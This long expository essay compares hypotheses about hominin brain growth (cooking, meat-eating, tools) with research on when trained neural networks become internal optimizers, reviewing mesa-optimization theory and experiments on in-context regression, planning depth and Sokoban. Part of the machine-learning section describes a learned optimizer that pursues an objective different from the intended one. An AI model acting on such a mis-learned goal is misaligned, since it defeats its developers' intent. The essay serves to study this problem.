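The team also reports that *Homo erectus* brains were very similar in size before and after good evidence of fire appears. Their list of fossils gives little support to this. The 13 finds that are at least a million years old average about 940 cubic centimeters, and the five that are half a million years old or younger average about 1,090 (using midpoints where the list gives a range). But steady growth for other reasons would produce the same increase, so the difference isn't evidence that cooking enlarged brains either.

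### Foraging skill in the brain-gut trade-off

Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, points out that Aiello and Wheeler's trade-off between gut and brain also included "more complex foraging behaviour", which *Homo erectus* needed to get a better diet. They mentioned it only in passing. In Key's revised scheme, diet and brain size affect each other. Early tools improve the diet, the extra energy supports a larger brain, and the larger brain makes better tools and harder foraging possible, which improves the diet again.

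This is the feedback loop that DeCasien described for fruit, with culture added. A monkey that already finds most of the ripe fruit in its range has little more to gain, but toolmakers can keep developing better blades, spears or new ways of hunting, so their loop could run longer.

Culture also complicates the idea that finding better food demands a large brain, because people can benefit from a tool they could not have invented. If one member of a group works out how to crack bones for marrow and the others copy the method, they get richer food with less mental effort than the inventor needed. Copying can still be demanding. Key describes evidence that making hand-axes takes long practice. Key also describes an experiment in which modern people with stronger connections beneath part of the left frontal lobe made hand-axes more skilfully. That result links toolmaking to the brain's wiring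 but doesn't show that a larger brain helps.

Key offers the loop as a feasible hypothesis but does not test it. He describes a similar "chicken and egg" problem with the hand. A bone feature that stabilizes the palm may have made large stone tools possible, or using such tools may have favored the feature. A loop is probably closer to the truth than a one-way cause, but it is harder to refute because it would fit whichever change came first.

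### What the dates show

Fossils and artifacts at least provide dates for both behavior and brain size, which Dunbar's 2026 comparison of living species could not. The table combines brain volumes from Cornélio and colleagues with dates from Key and a few from other sources.

| Change | Good evidence (millions of years ago) | Earlier or disputed evidence (millions of years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaked stone tools | 3.3 | 3.9, from a statistical estimate |
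| Regular meat-eating | about 2.5 | 3.4, from cut marks on two bones |
| Larger brains | 1.9 (800–880 cubic centimeters) | 2.4 (510–650 cubic centimeters) |
| Use of fire | about 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Making fire | 0.4 | none |

Cooking is hard to credit for the first large increase in brain size, which came about a million years before the first clear traces of cooking. Either people cooked throughout that time without leaving clear traces, or something else provided the energy. It is quite possible that the traces are missing, since most early sites are in the open air, and Ben-Dor and Barkai note that signs of fire survive poorly there. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* nevertheless calls cooking at 1.9 million years ago unlikely and suggests that pounding, slicing and fermenting food could have produced the same changes in teeth and gut.

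Using fire also doesn't require being able to make it. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were making fire at Barnham in England, and the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier* dates this to around 400,000 years ago. Before people could light a fire, they may have had to collect it from natural blazes. If so, they may have cooked only occasionally, which would do little for a brain that needs energy every day.

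Cooking fits the later growth of the brain better. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* appeared after the first strong evidence of fire, and on the 2012 figures they would have needed more than nine hours a day to live on raw food. But hunting also seems to have become more demanding in this period. Key cites a study that found larger brains in later humans who lived on grassland and steppe, where plants grow slowly. The researchers attributed this to more frequent and complex hunting of large animals. Such hunting would have provided more energy and also rewarded skill.

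Meat-eating began early enough to have contributed to the first increase in brain size, but the evidence that people started eating more meat then is weak. In *No sustained increase in zooarchaeological evidence for carnivory* (2022), Barr, Rowan and colleagues compiled data from eastern African sites between 2.5 and 1 million years old. Butchered bones became more common after *Homo erectus* appeared, but researchers had also collected more material from that period. After allowing for this, the team found no lasting increase. Rowan says in the University at Albany's *Meat May Not Have Made Us Human, After All* that there is "zero evidence for a shift" in how common meat-eating was. A shift may still have occurred, because the record is patchy and could easily hide one.

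Stone tools appeared a million years or more before the large increase in brain size. In the energetic explanation, tools made food richer and so provided the energy for brains to grow, while in the demand explanation, toolmaking favored cleverer individuals and brains slowly grew larger as a result. Both explanations have to account for the delay. Perhaps the first tools added little to the diet, or perhaps they took little more skill than a chimpanzee has.

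*Paranthropus*, a group of hominins with massive teeth, offers a rare comparison with *Homo* because it may have used tools without evolving a large brain. Its teeth were found with stone tools at a site about 2.9 million years old in Nyayanga, Kenya, and Key thinks it probably made some tools. Yet the later species *Paranthropus boisei*, which lived alongside early *Homo* for hundreds of thousands of years, had a brain of only about 500 cubic centimeters. Its teeth suggest that it still processed most of its food by chewing, so tools may have given it little extra energy, but they may also have played too small a part in its life to reward cleverness.

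To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to find periods when food quality and the skill needed to get food did not rise together. If brains grew after a change in climate made rich food easy to gather, without new tools or hunting methods, that would suggest that better food allowed larger brains. If they grew during a long period when people worked harder for poorer food, that would suggest that the difficulty of finding food favored larger brains. Recognizing either pattern would require closely dated evidence of diet, technique and brain size from the same population. Current dates for fire alone differ by several hundred thousand years, long enough for better food and larger brains to have reinforced each other many times.

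## Spare capacity and task demand in trained neural networks

In machine learning, engineers can choose a network's size and its training tasks separately. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps, usually by gradient descent, so that the network scores better on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when this process would produce a network that does some optimizing itself.

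### When the network is an optimizer too

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for better parameters. If the trained network also runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its search mesa-optimization, or learned optimization.

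Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap.

Suppose a network has to output a route through a maze. It could store the right route for every maze in its training data, apply a fixed rule such as following the left-hand wall, or search by comparing possible routes internally and outputting the shortest. Any of these might solve every training maze, and both the rule and the search would also solve many new ones. Researchers therefore usually have to examine a network's internal computations to find out whether it searches.

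Researchers also disagree about how much search is enough. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "mesa-optimization" to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers it studies fit a small predictive model to each sequence as they process it, using something like gradient descent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) objects that this kind of curve-fitting isn't agentic behavior, and offers as an agentic example a network that plans moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, reserves "search" for processes that evaluate several candidates and return the best. Its author thinks a network running five steps of gradient descent would hardly qualify.

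Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why learned optimization matters for safety. A network might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended. It might also search for the wrong thing, because training scores the network's outputs without directly checking its objective. They imagine training an agent to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that learned to look for red things would do perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors, it might skillfully find its way to some other red object, whereas a network that had only memorized routes would probably get lost.

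### Conditions that permit search

The 2019 paper lists conditions that make learned optimization more or less likely, and divides them into features of the task and features of the training method. Some conditions only make a search procedure possible, some reward it, and some make it require fewer resources than other solutions.

A neural network needs enough parameters to represent a search procedure. It also needs enough layers, because each layer performs one round of calculation and comparing many routes takes many rounds. A recurrent network can partly make up for having few layers by passing results from one time step to the next, so it can continue a search it has already begun.

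Hubinger and colleagues argue that large capacity makes a neural network more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself performs optimization, but also allows a mesa-optimizer to represent the intended objective more accurately.

Training must also be able to reach the solution. Gradient descent makes small improvements, so it is unlikely to assemble a search procedure whose parts are useless until most of them are in place. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyzed a simplified one-layer transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence. They proved that if the sequences' starting values meet a certain statistical condition, training produces a network that carries out one step of gradient descent on the sequence it is processing. Without that condition, it generally does not. The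 architecture can carry out this procedure either way, so capacity doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. But different data may also change which solution scores best, so the proof doesn't isolate the effect of reachability.

### Conditions that reward search

A network doesn't need to search to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, because a few simple rules are enough. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a network to learn a separate answer for each. Hubinger and colleagues think search is useful in such games because it can find a good move for the current position, even if that position never came up in training.

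They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose that a network faces N different situations, each of which needs a completely different solution. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of searching uses up f(x) of them, and the rest go toward tuning the network's responses, divided among all N situations. The total for each situation is therefore

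(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Training should favor the value of x that maximizes this total. As N increases, each situation gets less tuning, but the network can still apply its whole search to whichever one it faces.

For example, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x squared, a formula chosen only for convenience. According to the paper, a network's limited computing power also puts a maximum on x. In the last column, that maximum is 20.

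| Different situations (N) | Best amount of search (bits) | Best amount if capacity limits it to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

With 10 situations, extra capacity has no effect because the network already has more than it needs. With 100 situations, raising the maximum from 20 to 50 would raise the amount of search from 20 to 50. Similarly, more energy enlarged the brain only where energy was limiting its size.

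The model probably overstates how strongly varied tasks favor search. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model, and comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, point out two weaknesses. First, real tasks seldom need completely different solutions, so tuning for one task can help with others. The language model GPT-2, for example, did well on many tasks using one way of predicting text. Second, efficient search requires some knowledge of the domain, so a searcher should become harder to build as tasks become more varied. One of the paper's authors accepted the second point but thought the effect would be fairly small.

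*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related result for networks with a built-in planner. If the planner is flexible enough and different groups of tasks require incompatible ways of searching, a learned planner can outperform every fixed search rule. The theorem assumes both capacity and varied tasks, and it covers only how well such a planner could perform. It doesn't show that training would produce a planner in a network that lacked one.

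Tasks that involve people may also favor search. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need to represent planning, and could then use the same machinery for its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers could make learned optimization less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system. Engineers could also program a search procedure by hand, which leaves less for a learned one to add.

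### Conditions that make search cheap

A search procedure can be more compact than the answers it produces. Hubinger and colleagues give the extreme example of a single, very long maze. A general method for finding paths might take less information to describe than a list of every turn. If training strongly favored short descriptions, it could therefore produce a network that solves any maze after training on only one.

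For shorter mazes, the more compact solution depends on how many mazes there are. Suppose each maze has 20 two-way junctions, so a route takes 20 bits to store, and a general path-finding procedure takes 10,000 bits. If we ignore the space needed to recognize each maze, storing routes is more compact for fewer than 500 mazes, and the procedure is more compact for more than 500. A network with room for 1 million bits could store 50,000 routes. Between 500 and 50,000 mazes, either solution would fit, and which one the network learned would depend on how strongly training favored compactness. Beyond 50,000, the network could not store every route.

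With 100 times as much room, the network could store 5 million routes. Spare capacity can therefore make learned optimization less likely, because the network can memorize routes instead. But a network with room for fewer than 10,000 bits could not hold the path-finding procedure. Hubinger and colleagues note that a larger network can represent more procedures, while a smaller one has to compress its solutions to perform well.

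In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one commenter suspected that a chess network that did something like a tree search might stop if engineers enlarged it and repeated the training, because it would have room for a huge collection of rules of thumb. One of the paper's authors recalled that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was still very good without its hand-coded tree search but no longer superhuman, and suspected that its network did some searching internally anyway. Another participant invented a game that scrambles the position unpredictably after every move, so that rules of thumb would be useless. The first commenter agreed but had meant the claim to cover only realistic tasks.

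Engineers can make training favor compact solutions by penalizing large parameters or making parts of the network share parameters. Networks also seem to favor simple functions without any explicit penalty. A limit on computing time has the opposite effect, because it favors rules worked out during training over search, which must be repeated each time the network runs.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the argument from compactness. A very short program can be hopelessly slow, such as one that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. A network has to produce its answer with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and if it uses some of them for search, it has less left for better rules. The post also argues that training favors parameters with small values, which isn't the same as favoring short programs.

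This is a good reason to doubt that compactness alone would produce search. The argument is weaker where tasks are too varied for stored answers or rules to work well, and the post makes an exception for randomized mazes, which offer few shortcuts.

### Separating capacity from demand

Suppose a laboratory trains a small network on a few hundred mazes and a much larger network on millions, and finds that only the large one searches. The small network may have been too small to hold a search procedure, or it may have been able to solve its few mazes without one. Because the networks differed in both size and number of training mazes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. If the large network also trained for longer, training time is a third possible explanation.

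If capacity is the limit, as in the view that better food supplies the energy for large brains, then even narrow training rewards search to some extent, but small networks lack the capacity for it. If task demand is the limit, even small networks have enough capacity, but search is worthwhile only when tasks are varied.

| | Low task demand | High task demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | Capacity reading: no search. Demand reading: no search. | Capacity reading: no search. Demand reading: search. |
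| **High capacity** | Capacity reading: search. Demand reading: no search. | Capacity reading: search. Demand reading: search. |

Both readings predict what the laboratory found, because it compared low-capacity networks under low demand with high-capacity networks under high demand. To tell the readings apart, the laboratory would have to train a large network on a few hundred mazes and a small network on millions. If neither network searched, learned optimization would seem to need both capacity and demand.

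Memorization could also cause search to decrease as capacity grows. With the same training, the large network might store most of the millions of routes, while the small network would search because it couldn't store them.

The capacity reading requires the low-demand tasks in the table to be narrow but still reward search a little, because no amount of capacity should produce search in a network that only has to play tic-tac-toe. Whether capacity is high or low also depends on the task. A network with plenty of capacity for solving mazes might have far too little for playing chess.

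An engineer can train all four kinds of network. Biologists who compare species have only the combinations that evolution has produced.

### Where the analogy with diet breaks down

Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution. In their account, plants follow fairly simple responses that evolution has tuned, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. They call the analogy evocative but don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. It concerns the variety of an animal's environment, not the richness of its food.

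*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) addresses brain size more directly. The computation needed to train a network fully grows with the square of its size, so a network twice as large needs four times as much. By analogy, the paper suggests, a human brain twice the normal size might need too much training to be viable. It adds that metabolic demands may have set the limit instead. These comparisons are about evolution or brain size, and they apply only partly to diet.

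The same reasoning about evidence does apply to neural networks, because larger networks tend to get broader training, just as richer food tends to be harder to find.

A network's capacity corresponds more closely to the size of a brain than to the energy that supports it. Researchers who study diet try to explain why some brains are larger, whereas engineers choose a network's size before training and then need to explain how the trained network uses its capacity. The nearest equivalent of a rich diet is a large computing budget, which lets engineers build a larger network. Even conclusive evidence that food had limited brain size would therefore not show that capacity limits search.

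Brains and networks also differ in how energy use affects their size. An animal has to feed its brain every day, so natural selection should shrink brain tissue that is no longer useful. Gradient descent normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, and an unused parameter doesn't lower the network's score unless engineers add a penalty for it. Engineers still pay for the electricity, but the training objective doesn't include that expense. In the earlier model of brain size, richer food could either raise a ceiling or reduce the burden of each unit of brain. Extra parameters in a network only do something like raising the ceiling. Once the network's size is fixed, the main drawback of a search procedure is that it uses space and computing steps that other solutions could use.

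Spare capacity can also make search less likely by leaving room for memorization. Spare energy doesn't have this role in the diet hypotheses, which are meant to explain brain size, because a monkey that used extra energy to remember more fruit trees would still have a larger brain. Stored answers do use energy in an animal. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022) assumes in its model that the brain mass needed for memory grows in proportion to the number of conditions an animal encounters and how long they last. If biologists asked instead whether fruit-eaters plan their routes or remember them, they might find that spare energy makes planning less likely in much the same way. *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*, another forum post, makes a similar argument about intelligence in general, that when a brain has room to grow, adding more patterns of the same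 kind is easier than developing better abstractions.

Size is only a rough guide to ability in both brains and neural networks. *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* points out that apes seem to be smarter than elephants, although elephants have much larger brains. Hubinger and colleagues give an extreme example from machine learning, a system that learns a separate answer for every possible input and so never searches for one, however many answers it holds.

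A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* used this kind of system to distinguish how much a model can store from how wide a range of procedures it can learn. A co-author of the paper replied that the two were basically the same, and changed the paper's term from "algorithmic range" to "model capacity". The commenter's distinction is worth keeping, because parameter count mostly measures storage. Two networks might each have a million parameters, one with 2 layers and the other with 50. They could store about the same number of routes, but the deeper one could carry out 25 times as many sequential steps per output.

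## Experiments that vary network size and training tasks

The maze experiment was hypothetical, but researchers have trained real networks on problems that a network can solve either by storing answers or by using a general procedure. Regression problems are the most useful, because the best solution of each kind has an exact formula.

### Two solutions to a regression problem

In these experiments, a transformer has to infer a rule from a series of examples. Each example is a list of numbers, x, and a result, y. The rule multiplies each number in x by a hidden weight, then adds up the products and a little random noise to get y. Each set of hidden weights, w, defines one task. After several examples from the same task, the transformer gets a new x and has to predict its y. Its parameters don't change while it does this, so it has to infer w from the input alone, which researchers call in-context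 learning.

The training data come from a fixed set of M tasks. One solution is to store all M and check which of them fit the examples. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored tasks:

estimate of w = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

pᵢ = exp(−(total squared error of task i on the examples) ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the examples badly gets a weight close to zero.

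The other solution is ridge regression, which finds the weights that best fit the examples, with a small penalty for large weights:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the example inputs, Y contains their results, and I is the identity matrix. The formula has no term for the training tasks, so it works just as well on a task that wasn't used in training.

Suppose there is only one hidden weight, the noise variance is 0.125, and the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. If the input contains a single example from the second task, with x = 1 and y = 3, the weighted average gives 3.00 and ridge regression gives 2.67, so storing the tasks is better. But if the true weight is 2.5, which was not a training task, ten examples with x = 1 and y = 2.5 bring the ridge estimate to 2.47, while the weighted average stays at 3.00.

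For any finite number of tasks, the weighted average is the best possible solution on the training data. Its advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because the stored tasks start to cover the whole range of possible weights.

### The task-diversity threshold

In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that transformers learn something close to the weighted average when trained on few tasks, and to ridge regression once the number of tasks passes a threshold. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), using tasks of eight weights each and a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The fully trained networks behaved like the weighted average with 128 tasks or fewer, like ridge regression with 362 or more, and somewhere in between with 182 or 256.

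This looks like an effect of task demand, since the network was the same size throughout. The team also trained three smaller networks, which switched to the general solution at slightly lower levels of task diversity, where the larger network was still storing tasks. That is the opposite of what the capacity reading predicts, and it fits the argument that spare capacity leaves room for memorization.

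It is less clear that the larger network switched because it ran out of room. Storing 256 tasks takes only 2,048 numbers, less than 0.1% of the network's parameters. But the network would also need a way to compare every stored task with the examples, and Carroll and colleagues don't rule out a capacity limit.

They were mainly interested in what happened during training. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and became better at new tasks. Then they moved toward the weighted average and lost much of that ability. The researchers explain this as a changing balance between error and complexity, using a result from Bayesian statistics. After n training examples, the solution with the lowest value of

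n × error + complexity × log n

should be the preferred one. Suppose a general solution has an error of 0.20 and a complexity of 50, while a memorizing solution has an error of 0.19 and a complexity of 100. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The general solution is ahead until about 55,000 examples, after which its extra error outweighs its simplicity.

Their estimates of complexity broadly fit this explanation. The complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began to appear. But the theory also predicts that memorization will always take over eventually, and above the threshold it never did. The networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or they may have become harder to change late in training. Gradient descent also may not follow the Bayesian formula closely enough.

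So a preference for compact solutions, which Hubinger and colleagues listed among the conditions for learned optimization, may be strongest early in training. Testing one of these networks halfway through training could reveal a general procedure that later disappears.

### More tasks or less data per task?

An experiment that adds tasks without adding training data also reduces the data for each task. If a network trains on a million sequences, each of 100 tasks gets 10,000 of them, but each of 1,000 tasks gets only 1,000. The network may then stop memorizing because it has too many tasks to store, or because it gets too few examples of each to learn it.

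Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They used several kinds of task, but ran this test on sequences made from six different symbols, in which each symbol depends on the one before. A task is a table of probabilities for what follows each symbol. A network can store the tables it saw in training and work out which one produced the current sequence. It can also make predictions without those tables, by counting how often one symbol has followed another in the current sequence. If B has followed A in six of eight cases so far, it predicts B after A with a probability of about 75 percent.

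Three common tasks supplied 90 percent of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10 percent. The researchers compared each network's predictions with those of the two ideal solutions. In the table below, a negative score means the network was closer to retrieving stored tasks, and a positive score means it was closer to the general solution. Width is the number of values that represent each symbol as it passes from layer to layer. The last column converts the researchers' estimates from powers of 2 into numbers of tasks.

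| Width | 16 rare tasks | 64 rare tasks | 256 rare tasks | 1,024 rare tasks | Rare tasks at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.88 | +0.84 | +2.02 | +1.99 | about 32 |
| 64 | −2.42 | −0.45 | +2.09 | +2.46 | about 84 |
| 128 | −2.99 | −1.45 | +0.90 | +2.99 | about 147 |
| 256 | −3.65 | −2.41 | −0.48 | +2.81 | about 315 |
| 512 | −3.99 | −2.80 | −1.16 | +2.77 | about 388 |

The corners of this table fill the two-by-two table of capacity and task demand, if we count any general solution and not only search. Narrow and wide networks both retrieved stored tasks when there were 16 rare tasks and generalized when there were 1,024, as the demand reading predicts. In the middle columns, width had the opposite effect from the one the capacity reading predicts. With 256 rare tasks, the three narrower networks generalized and the two widest relied on stored tasks.

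Making the network 16 times as wide raised the switching point about twelvefold, from 2^5.0 to 2^8.6. Most of the increase came from the first few doublings in width, and the last one, from 256 to 512, added little.

Next, the researchers kept the width at 128 and fixed each rare task's share of the training data, so the rare tasks' combined share rose from under 1 percent with four tasks to 40 percent with 256. The network now stayed closer to retrieval at every number of tasks they could test this way. With 256 rare tasks, its score was −0.56, compared with +0.90 when each task had a quarter as much data.

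Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the switch, not the number of tasks. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong. They couldn't run the full test with 1,024 tasks because the rare tasks would have needed 160 percent of the training data. They gave the rare tasks 80 percent instead, half the intended amount for each, and the network generalized, with a score of +1.75. In the original experiment, 128 rare tasks sharing 10 percent of the data would have received the same amount each. The network switched at about 147 tasks, so at 128 it should still have been slightly closer to retrieval. With equal data per task, having more tasks therefore seems to have produced more generalization.

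That comparison also has a problem, because rare tasks made up 80 percent of training in one case and 10 percent in the other. The researchers could settle the question by training for longer as they add tasks, which would keep both the mixture and the data per task constant.

The earlier regression experiments have the same weakness, because Carroll and colleagues divided training equally among the tasks. Their threshold could result from the number of tasks, the amount of data per task, or both. Similarly, a fruit-eater's large brain could result from the richness of its food, the difficulty of finding it, or both.

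Yan and colleagues found that a single network could use both solutions, stored tasks for familiar sequences and the general solution for new ones, and that it represented them in nearly separate parts of its internal activity. When they removed the part associated with new tasks, the network lost almost all the benefit of seeing examples from a new task, but its performance on the three common tasks barely changed. Removing the other part had the opposite effect. Evidence that a network has memorized its training tasks therefore doesn't show that it lacks a general procedure.

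### Generalizing without searching

Neither general solution described so far requires a search. One is to count which symbol follows which, and the other is to apply the ridge regression formula. The formula gives the best answer by a certain standard, but a network can calculate it without comparing alternatives.

Von Oswald and colleagues looked inside transformers for a process that improves its answer step by step. Their networks had to predict the next observation in a sequence. In the simplest version, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise, and every sequence has a new random matrix. A network can't make the best possible predictions by memorizing matrices, so task demand is high in every condition. The researchers varied the number of layers, which is one part of capacity.

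Researchers trained probes, which are simple linear decoders, to read particular quantities from the network's internal activity. After the first layer, the activity for each observation also contained the previous observation. This gave later layers pairs of consecutive observations, much like a small training set. Another probe could read the next observation more accurately from deeper layers and later in the sequence. That would happen if each layer improved an internal model of the sequence, but also in almost any network that predicts well.

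A more specific probe tested for an intermediate result that a fast optimization method would need and an unrelated method probably wouldn't. This result also became easier to read in deeper layers. The best evidence came from comparing whole networks with the proposed algorithm. A network with one simplified attention layer (attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions) matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, prediction errors fell over the course of a sequence almost exactly as they would for three and seven steps of the researchers' algorithm, which had been tuned to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

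Another explanation of in-context learning is that the network finds earlier observations similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. The first layer would do the same job under either explanation. But this method gets much worse as observations contain more numbers, and it needs attention to pick out a few close matches. In the trained networks, every attention layer after the first behaved almost linearly when observations were large, which fits the optimization account better.

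Even so, one step of gradient descent is a long way from planning a route through a maze. If the internal model starts at zero, a single step gives

prediction = η × sum of [(observation after sᵢ) × (similarity of sᵢ to the current observation)]

where sᵢ is an earlier observation, η is a fixed step size, and similarity means the product of the two observations, number by number, added up. The network adds together everything that came next, giving more weight to what followed similar observations. It never proposes two predictions and keeps the better one.

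With more layers, the process looks more like optimization because each step builds on the last. Whether it counts as learned optimization depends on the definition, as the earlier dispute over the term showed. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a concrete toy model.

### How many steps ahead a network can plan

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested something closer to planning. They gave networks a map with a starting point and several branches of equal length, and named the end of one branch as the target. The network had to give the first step toward the target without writing down any intermediate steps. All the branches looked alike near the start, so the network had to connect the target to the start before answering.

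Each network trained on maps of a single depth, and training rewarded only the final answer. The researchers then recorded the greatest depth at which a network did better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training of a language model | 3 |
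| Qwen 3-32B | Further training of a language model | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training of a language model | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Worked examples in its input, no further training | 7 |

Guesswork and local clues don't help with these maps, so task demand was high throughout. Capacity was low in the small transformer and far higher in the language models. Qwen 2.5-7B has thousands of times as many parameters as the small transformer but reached the same depth, although it handled more branches.

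The language models in this comparison had also trained on vast amounts of text before they were given a map, so any advantage could come from their size or from that training. Enlarging the small transformer tests capacity more directly, and adding layers, width or attention heads did not get it past three steps.

Below the limit, the networks first learned to name any neighbor of the starting point, which is no better than guessing among the branches. Then they either learned the full method and quickly reached perfect accuracy, or stayed at chance. When the small transformer failed, it memorized its training maps.

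Other results suggest that the networks could carry out deeper plans than they could discover. Language models trained on shallower maps could solve some maps up to eight steps deep, although models trained directly on depths of six or more did no better than guessing. When the researchers taught a model to write out each step, it solved maps 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing out any steps.

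This is hard to explain by capacity or demand alone. A small network has room for the procedure, and the task rewards nothing else, yet the network doesn't learn it in training. Part of a six-step method scores no better than guessing, so gradient descent can't build up the whole method through small improvements. Shallow problems reward the early parts. The two-by-two table leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that a network will learn a procedure if it has enough room and the tasks reward it.

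The maps also require less searching than they seem to. The network would have to choose among branches if it worked forward from the start, but it has only one path to follow if it works backward from the target. The small transformer appears to have used this. When it succeeded on maps with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the start. This counts as looking ahead for the purpose of choosing a first step, but it requires only a chain of simple lookups.

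### Artificial foragers

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a problem much like the one Milton described for fruit-eating monkeys. The agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 squares, and see only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They have to find food that runs out in places, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Every episode has a new layout, so an agent can't rely on locations it learned in training.

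The main agent used a recurrent network with 512 units and no built-in map or planner. In a new world it moved in widening loops. Later it returned to food patches by direct routes, preferring patches where it had eaten less and avoiding those where it had met more predators.

The researchers call this planning-like behavior, and the caution is appropriate because an agent that remembered good patches and headed for the one with the best record would behave in much the same way without comparing possible routes. In some experiments, training also helped by requiring the network to report its own position as well as survive, which encouraged it to keep track of where it was. Removing this task made agents do worse in large worlds but not in small ones.

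A network with 64 units did worse than the one with 512, and so did a network with no recurrent connections, which can't carry memories forward. Cutting about 90 percent of the connections in the 512-unit network did little harm, but the same cut hurt a network with 128 units. A tenth of the roughly 262,000 possible connections among 512 units is about 26,000, which is still more than the 16,384 possible among 128 units.

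These comparisons cover low and high capacity under high task demand. Of the evidence here, they come closest to supporting the capacity reading, because a larger network with the same training did better. But they measured how well the agents performed, so the 64-unit agent may have planned badly, planned less, or had too little memory for any strategy to work well. And without agents trained on one fixed, easily memorized layout, we can't tell whether 512 units would have produced the same behavior when the task didn't require it.

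### A plan inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. The researchers found that parts of its internal state work like a map of future moves. For example, strong activity at a square in one "right" channel means that a box reaching that square will go right.

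The network builds a plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This process comes closest to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search because it tries possible routes and drops those that fail, unlike the one-step predictor or the backward chain of lookups.

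The researchers also checked that the network uses these channels. Of its channels, 59 store paths. When the researchers erased what these had carried over from earlier at each step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by about 58 percent. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by about 11 percent. The number of channels erased explains only part of the gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by about 41 percent. By changing activity in the channels for box and agent movement, the researchers could make the network take a different move 88 percent of the time.

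Some of these channels predicted moves more than ten steps away, farther than any of the language models did on the branching maps. One likely reason is that the network applies the same small set of connections at every square and repeats them several times before each move, so a rule for extending a path by one square can produce a long path. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the strength of its path-extending connections by 1.4.

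Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and connections, so the result isn't a fluke of one training run. But neither network size nor the variety of puzzles changed, so the experiment covers only one of the four combinations of capacity and demand, the one where both are high. If researchers trained networks of the same design for the other three, they could look for path channels in each network instead of inferring from its score that it searches.
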